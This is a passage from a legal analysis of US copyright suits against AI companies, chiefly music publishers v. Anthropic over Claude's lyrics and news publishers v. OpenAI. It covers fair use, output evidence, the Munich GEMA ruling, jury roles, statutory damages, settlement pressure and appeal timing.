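Anthropic says the publishers have proved neither. It also told Lee in April that the publishers, after almost two years of gathering evidence, had "not identified a single work in suit" from which it removed the information, according to MLex's *Anthropic argues using music lyrics to train AI is fair use* (2026). The publishers' best evidence of intent would be proof that Anthropic's founders chose the tool Newspaper because it strips out notices. Anthropic could defend the choice much more easily if the tool just happened to discard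 them.

OpenAI makes the same defence in New York. It says web pages are full of code and other clutter, and a program that extracts the readable text will lose some notices as a side effect. It cites two 2026 decisions, one from a trial court in Lee's district, to argue that treating all text the same way does not show an intention to remove notices. If Lee agreed with Anthropic on intent, OpenAI could cite her decision too. If she found only that the music publishers had failed to identify a song whose notice Anthropic removed, the news publishers could distinguish their case by producing articles that had lost their notices.

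Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* describes a broader argument in the second suit. Anthropic says the law covers removing information only from a complete work, which for a song means the whole composition, and the publishers have never alleged that Anthropic had whole compositions. If so, the claim would be of little use to lyrics owners when a web page has only the words. A judge might hesitate to accept this argument because lyrics can have their own copyright.

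The publishers' output evidence may also undercut this claim. They say Claude often identified the song it was reciting. That is good proof of copying, but an answer that names the song does little to hide where the words came from. OpenAI makes a similar argument. Its expert examined 68 alleged reproductions of news articles and concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63.

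Damages for this kind of violation run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. Assuming one violation per song, the total in the lyrics case would be about $1.2 million to $12.5 million, far below the maximum for infringement. On the same assumption, damages for the 20,517 works in the second suit could reach $513 million if the publishers revive the claim, which Lee probably dismissed in November.

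### Twenty-four passages in 20 million chats

The news publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft have much weaker evidence of copied outputs than the music publishers do. OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word passages in 20 million chats, and the news publishers' own experts found rates no higher than that. The longest passages were 29 and 43 words, according to PPC Land.

OpenAI's figure comes to about 1,200 reproductions in every billion chats. It is not directly comparable with the music publishers' 499 songs out of 499, because OpenAI's expert sampled what people ordinarily ask, while the investigators in the lyrics case asked Claude for particular songs. People also have more reason to ask a chatbot for the words of a song than for the full text of an old news story.

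The news publishers' experts deliberately tested OpenAI's models with more than 250 million prompts, using models and settings that ordinary users do not have. OpenAI says they extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles in the case, and on average less than 4.4% of each such article. Out of 10.8 million articles, 2.6% would be about 280,000. But 4.4% of a 1,000-word article is 44 words, which may be too little to infringe and may consist largely of facts. In OpenAI's own test, prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles produced more than 68,000 answers and no reproductions.

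A ruling by Lee on investigators' prompts would matter a great deal to the news publishers. They can argue about a large number of articles if their experts' results count as infringing copies, but very few if only real conversations count, unless other records contain more. The publishers are not asking for judgment on OpenAI's outputs until Judge Stein rules on the pending sanctions request.

In the New York case, Stein is bound by the *Cablevision* decision, Anthropic's best precedent on who makes the copy, but Lee is not. If she ruled that users are responsible, Stein could agree and cite *Cablevision*, a decision of his own appeals court. If she ruled that Anthropic is responsible, the news publishers would have to persuade him that her reasoning is consistent with *Cablevision*. They could point out that Cablevision's subscribers chose a particular programme, whereas someone who asks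 Copilot about a hurricane does not choose whose article it will copy.

The news publishers also complain about tools that outsiders have built on OpenAI's platform, such as Bypass Paywall and NYTimesGPT. A person who uses one presumably knows what it is for, and so looks more like the copier than a Claude customer who wanted a poem does. After *Cox*, such a tool might count as a service tailored to infringement. OpenAI could reply that its own platform isn't tailored to infringement, and that any claim should be against whoever built the tool.

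### Pictures and recordings

A ruling on outputs may help film studios more than the visual artists suing Stability AI. Disney and the film studio Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of characters such as Darth Vader. Copyright protects a distinctive character even in a new pose, so a picture can infringe without matching any frame of a film. If a user asks only for a villain in black armour and gets Darth Vader, the studios could cite a ruling that Anthropic is responsible for lyrics the user didn't ask for. A user who types the character's name is more like the fan who requests "Kettle for Two".

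Individual artists mostly object to pictures in their style. Like the toothbrush song, those pictures don't copy a particular work, so it doesn't matter who caused them. Lee's ruling on responsibility would become relevant only if an artist had an image close to a particular painting.

For music generators, the ruling would help song publishers more than record companies. If Suno generated the chorus of "Kettle for Two" in a new voice, it would copy the words and perhaps the tune, but not the record company's recording. The record companies have focused on training and on how the generators got their recordings. In April 2026 a New York judge let Sony pursue a claim that Udio got around YouTube's protections against downloading, as Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026) reported. Lee's ruling on Claude's answers would not affect that claim.

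### The Munich ruling

A German court has already decided a very similar case. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". ChatGPT had produced much of their lyrics in response to simple requests. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA.

The German court held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models and run them. It thought a user who provoked an output might be responsible, but that a short request for a song's words did not go that far. The music publishers want Lee to take a similar position, and the German ruling covered the kind of request on which Anthropic's argument is strongest. Lee could find the reasoning sensible, but the German judges were not applying the American rule on volitional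 conduct, and their decision has no authority in the United States.

German law also has no general fair-use defence. OpenAI relied on an exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them. The court accepted that the exception can cover preparing data for training, but held that it does not cover a model that has memorised the works. An American judge could agree that a model has memorised a song and still find the training transformative, as Alsup did when he assumed that a model had memorised books.

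The German ruling was open to appeal, and OpenAI said it disagreed. Its most far-reaching holding for AI companies is that memorised lyrics are copies inside the model. A week earlier, London's High Court had reached a different conclusion about Stability AI's image generator, finding that it did not store the pictures it had learned from. US law defines a copy broadly enough to include something people can read only with the help of a machine, so the publishers could make the German argument to Lee. If she accepted it, guardrails would not be a complete answer even for future users, because the copy would remain in the model after Claude stopped outputting it.

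## Whether a jury will decide

Lee will decide whether Anthropic's training was fair use even if the lyrics case goes to trial. Jurors could settle disputed facts that she needs for that decision, such as whether Claude has cost the publishers any income. If the publishers win on infringement, a jury would also decide how much Anthropic must pay. The case will probably go to trial unless the parties settle or Anthropic wins completely.

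### Facts for the jury, law for the judge

The Supreme Court explained this division in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), a case about the Android phone system. In 2016, a San Francisco jury found that Google's copying of Oracle's code was fair use. Judge Alsup, who later ruled in *Bartz*, presided over the trial. An appeals court decided the question for itself and ruled for Oracle. Google argued that the constitutional right to a jury trial protected the verdict. The Supreme Court disagreed because fair use is ultimately a legal question for judges, but it still ruled for Google because it thought the appeals court had answered that question incorrectly.

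Judges must still respect a jury's findings on the underlying facts. The Court's examples were how much of a work the defendant copied and whether the copying harmed the market for it. In the lyrics case, a jury could decide whether songs with lyrics by Claude have reduced how often the publishers' songs are played. Lee would decide whether that loss counts as harm under copyright law. If she agrees with Alsup that it never does, nobody needs to measure it. If she agrees with Chhabria that it can, the size of the loss could become the main question at a trial.

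Juries have more power over damages. In *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures Television* (1998), Elvin Feltner's television stations had kept broadcasting shows such as *Who's the Boss?* after losing the licences. A judge set the damages at $8.8 million, or $20,000 for each of 440 episodes. The Supreme Court held that Feltner had a constitutional right to have a jury set the amount. A jury then awarded $31.68 million, or $72,000 an episode.

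### The judge who changed his mind

A judge's view of the law can determine whether there are any facts for a jury to decide. In 2023 Stephanos Bibas, the trial judge in *Ross*, left most of the fair-use dispute to a jury. He would consider Ross's use of Westlaw's headnotes transformative if its program only analyzed their language to learn how to find passages in court opinions, but not if it reproduced the Westlaw editors' drafting. He also wanted jurors to consider whether there was a market for headnotes as training data, and even whether the public gained more from protecting Westlaw or from letting Ross copy.

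In August 2024, Bibas postponed the trial shortly before it was due to start and asked for new briefs. The following February he decided fair use himself and left smaller questions to a jury, including whether some of the copyrights had expired. The main change was in his view of the law. He now compared the purposes of the two finished products, so he no longer needed a jury to determine how the program had processed the headnotes.

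Lee could make one disputed fact, how often Claude gave lyrics to ordinary customers, irrelevant in the same way. She may not need to know it if she judges training separately from Claude's answers, but it could be central if she treats training and answers as one use.

### Why Lee could refuse both requests

Both sides say Lee can decide fair use without a trial. In their March motion, Concord Music Group and the other publishers cite Ninth Circuit precedent for doing so. But she has to consider each request separately and give the side opposing it the benefit of any reasonable doubt about the facts.

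For example, the two sides disagree about whether Claude draws people away from licensed lyrics sites. When Lee considers the publishers' request, she must accept that a jury could believe Anthropic's expert, who found that Claude had not reduced interest in online lyrics. For Anthropic's request, she must accept that a jury could believe the publishers' evidence that Claude does the same job as the licensed sites. If this disagreement could change the result, neither side can win without a trial.

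Anthropic has the harder task on fair use because it must prove the defence. The publishers quote the Supreme Court's warning in *Campbell* that a defendant will have difficulty "without favorable evidence about relevant markets". To win before trial, Anthropic needs evidence so strong that no reasonable jury could reject it. The publishers can win by showing that Anthropic has no real evidence for an essential part of the defence. However, the publishers must prove infringement, including who caused the copies in Claude's answers.

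Lee complained on 30 October that the categories of output were unclear, which makes a partial refusal more likely. She can hardly call the facts about an output undisputed if she doesn't know which outputs the parties mean. She could rule on lyrics that Claude recited in full and leave the altered or mixed ones for trial.

### Which experts a jury may hear

Lee held the 30 October hearing because she had not finished with the parties' motions to exclude expert witnesses, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music v. Anthropic*. Lawyers call these Daubert motions, after a 1993 Supreme Court case. The side offering an expert must show that the testimony rests on enough facts and a reliable method. If it cannot, the judge excludes the testimony from both trial and summary judgment.

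Excluding an expert can therefore remove a factual dispute. If Lee excluded Anthropic's evidence about interest in online lyrics, the company would have much less evidence that Claude does not replace lyrics sites, and she might decide that point for the publishers without a jury. If she excluded the publishers' main evidence of lost royalties, they would be in much the same position as the authors who lost to Meta.

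Allowing experts on both sides makes it more likely that a jury will decide. Lee can decide whether an economist's method is sound enough for a jury to hear, but if two sound studies reach different conclusions on a fact that matters, the jury chooses between them.

The publishers would probably lose little if Lee excluded the analysis by Robert Leonard, a linguistics professor. Leonard compared Claude's answers with the publishers' lyrics and found substantially word-for-word overlap, but Lee could see most of that by reading the two texts side by side.

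In May 2025, a magistrate judge struck out part of a report by one of Anthropic's experts because it cited a study that did not exist. Claude introduced the error when one of the company's lawyers used it to help draft the report. The judge called the problem serious but "not quite so grave as it first appeared", according to Law360.

A case may also depend on what experts say about memorisation. In a San Francisco case, authors are defending an expert who used a language model to help test whether an AI system had memorised their styles and works. They argue that the standard for admitting expert testimony is low and that the expert easily meets it, according to Mealey's *Authors* (2026). If judges generally set the standard that low, more disputes about memorisation will reach juries.

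### From the ruling to a trial

If Lee granted everything Anthropic asked for, she would enter final judgment, and the publishers would normally have 30 days to appeal. If the copyright-information claim survived, a jury might still have to hear it.

If the publishers won, Lee would still have to deal with Anthropic's other defences unless the publishers persuaded the company to withdraw them. Anthropic has also suggested that the publishers and BMG may disagree about who owns some of the songs. In her April order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Lee asked the parties whether she could rule on summary judgment before resolving any such disputes. After that, a jury would decide whether Anthropic had infringed wilfully and set the damages.

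If Lee refused both requests, or decided only some of the issues, a jury would hear evidence on the facts she needed to decide fair use. She could give jurors a form with specific questions, such as whether Anthropic trained Claude to supply lyrics on request and whether the publishers lost licensing income as a result. In *Google v. Oracle*, the jury answered only whether the copying was fair, so the appeals judges had to infer which facts it had accepted.

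### What Anthropic could owe

At any time before final judgment, the publishers can choose statutory damages, which would not require them to prove their losses. The range is $750 to $30,000 a work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The table applies those limits, the approximate rate from the Bartz settlement and the Feltner jury's figure to the 499 songs in the lyrics case and to a round 20,000 songs for the second suit.

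| Amount per song | 499 songs | 20,000 songs |
|---|---|---|
| $750 (legal minimum) | $374,250 | $15 million |
| $3,000 (Bartz settlement) | $1.5 million | $60 million |
| $30,000 (maximum if not wilful) | $14.97 million | $600 million |
| $72,000 (Feltner jury) | $35.9 million | $1.44 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum if wilful) | $74.85 million | $3 billion |

A finding of wilfulness raises the maximum statutory damages fivefold. The publishers would have to show that Anthropic knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk. Anthropic could tell jurors that it honestly believed training was fair use, and that two federal judges and the Justice Department later agreed. That argument would be much weaker for lyrics reproduced in its models' output, since Amodei testified that such output is against the law.

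Within one lawsuit, the law allows one statutory award per song, however many times the defendant copied it. The publishers therefore cannot collect twice for a song that Anthropic used in training and that Claude also recited. If Lee approved the training but held Anthropic responsible for Claude's answers, the publishers could still win the maximum of $74.85 million, provided they proved an infringing answer for every song. If she refused to count their investigators' prompts and they could prove infringement of only 100 songs from customers' records, the possible award would fall to between $75,000 and $15 million.

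The publishers could instead try to prove and recover their actual losses, along with any profits Anthropic made from the infringement. A magistrate judge gave them until seven days after evidence-gathering ends to update their damages calculation, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. In October 2025, Lee declined to move up the deadlines for their estimates, Mealey's reported in *Judge Won't Hasten Damages Deadline, Says Anthropic Must Face Copyright Claims* (2025). Actual losses are hard to prove when the complaint is partly that a royalty pool has shrunk, so statutory damages seem the more likely choice.

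### Pressure to settle

The Bartz case shows how an approaching trial can force a settlement. Alsup had set a December 2025 trial on how much Anthropic owed for the pirated library, according to Claims Journal (2025). Anthropic asked him to pause the case so the Ninth Circuit could review it first. He denied the request, writing that the company "has refused to come clean" about which pirated works it had used and why it kept them all, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Denied Bid to Delay Groundbreaking AI Copyright Trial* reported. Facing a jury that could award billions of dollars, with no appeals court likely to step in beforehand, Anthropic settled in August 2025.

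A company can reasonably settle even if it expects to win. If Anthropic thought it had a 10% chance of losing $3 billion in the second suit, its expected loss would be $300 million, five times what it would pay at the Bartz rate. Anthropic has far less reason to settle the lyrics case alone, because even the maximum award is about 0.02% of the $380 billion valuation that the publishers cite.

The publishers face risks too. A jury could find that they had suffered little harm and award close to the minimum of $374,250, which would cover very little of the cost of a three-year lawsuit. If they won, Lee could order Anthropic to pay their legal fees, but she would not have to. A ruling that anyone may train on their lyrics for free could also cost them more in lost licences than the case is worth.

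### No trial date

As of December 2025, the publishers' case was due to go to trial in September 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Will Continue to Dominate California IP Litigation in 2026* (2025). Lee postponed the trial in February 2026 and wrote in her April order that she would revisit the date later. She had not announced a new date by early December. But she was already thinking about a trial when she sent the lawyers questions in October, before the hearing, because one of the headings was "Trial Management."

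Lee has to rule on summary judgment before any jury trial. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee stays Concord Music v. Anthropic I 90 days* (2026) assumed a two-month wait and estimated a decision around 21 December, but said the ruling could easily slip into 2027. It based the estimate on Alsup, who ruled 39 days after the hearing in Bartz, and Chhabria, who took about eight weeks. Lee took longer than either to rule on the injunction, and she also has the remaining expert motions to decide.

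### Getting to the Ninth Circuit

The losing side can normally appeal only after a final judgment on the whole case, so a complete win for Anthropic would ordinarily get the case to the Ninth Circuit fastest. If the publishers won on infringement, Anthropic would usually have to wait until a jury had set the damages. An appeal would take longest if Lee refused both requests, because the facts would have to be tried before she decided fair use.

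Lee could shorten the wait by certifying a question for early appeal. She would have to find that it was an important legal question on which judges could reasonably disagree, and that answering it might end the lawsuit sooner. The appeals court would also have to agree to hear the appeal. Bibas used this procedure in *Ross*, and Montgomery-Reeves notes that both sides had asked for it.

Judges in northern California have been less willing to allow early appeals. Williams reports in *AI Litigation Tracker* that Chhabria turned down the thirteen authors' request for one in their case against Meta. The authors wanted the Ninth Circuit to decide whether pirating a work for training is infringement even if the later use is fair. Chhabria found the question difficult but expected a final judgment soon. Lee could refuse for the same reason if only a short damages trial remained. The argument for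 an early appeal would be stronger if the parties faced a long trial under a legal theory that the Ninth Circuit might reject.

If the publishers won and Lee ordered Anthropic to stop training on their lyrics, the company could also appeal that injunction immediately, even before damages were decided. The Ninth Circuit would probably have to consider fair use to decide whether the order was justified.

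Even an early appeal is slow. In *Ross*, the Third Circuit ruled about sixteen months after Bibas permitted the appeal in May 2025. If an appeal from Lee's ruling began in early 2027 and took as long, the Ninth Circuit would rule around the middle of 2028.

### What a first verdict would settle

A verdict in the lyrics case could directly affect the other music suits against Anthropic. Lee has seven music copyright cases against the company, including the lyrics case, and has put the most recent ones on hold until she rules on the publishers' next complaint in the second suit, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music v. Anthropic II*. If a jury found that Anthropic had trained Claude to supply lyrics, the other plaintiffs could ask Lee to stop the company from contesting that fact again. She could agree if the finding was essential to the verdict and she thought doing so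 was fair. If Anthropic won, it could not hold BMG to the jury's findings, because BMG had no chance to present its own evidence in the lyrics case.

A verdict would also give both sides in the second suit a dollar amount per song. Lee has suggested trying a representative sample of that suit's thousands of works first. The 499 songs in the lyrics case could partly serve as that sample if they went to trial earlier, although the second suit also involves pirated files, which might make a jury angrier and its award larger.

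The verdict would not bind OpenAI, Google or any other company outside the case. Jurors do not explain their reasoning, so another judge could learn little about fair use from their answers. A figure for songs also would not settle how to count other kinds of work. The news publishers suing OpenAI want damages for each article, not each issue of a newspaper, according to PPC Land. If each of the 10.8 million works in that case qualified separately, minimum damages of $750 apiece would total $8.1 billion.

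Other companies would also have reason to wait for an appeal before treating a large award as the going rate. In 2019 a Virginia jury ordered Cox to pay record companies $1 billion for 10,017 works, or about $99,800 each, but an appeals court threw out the award in 2024.
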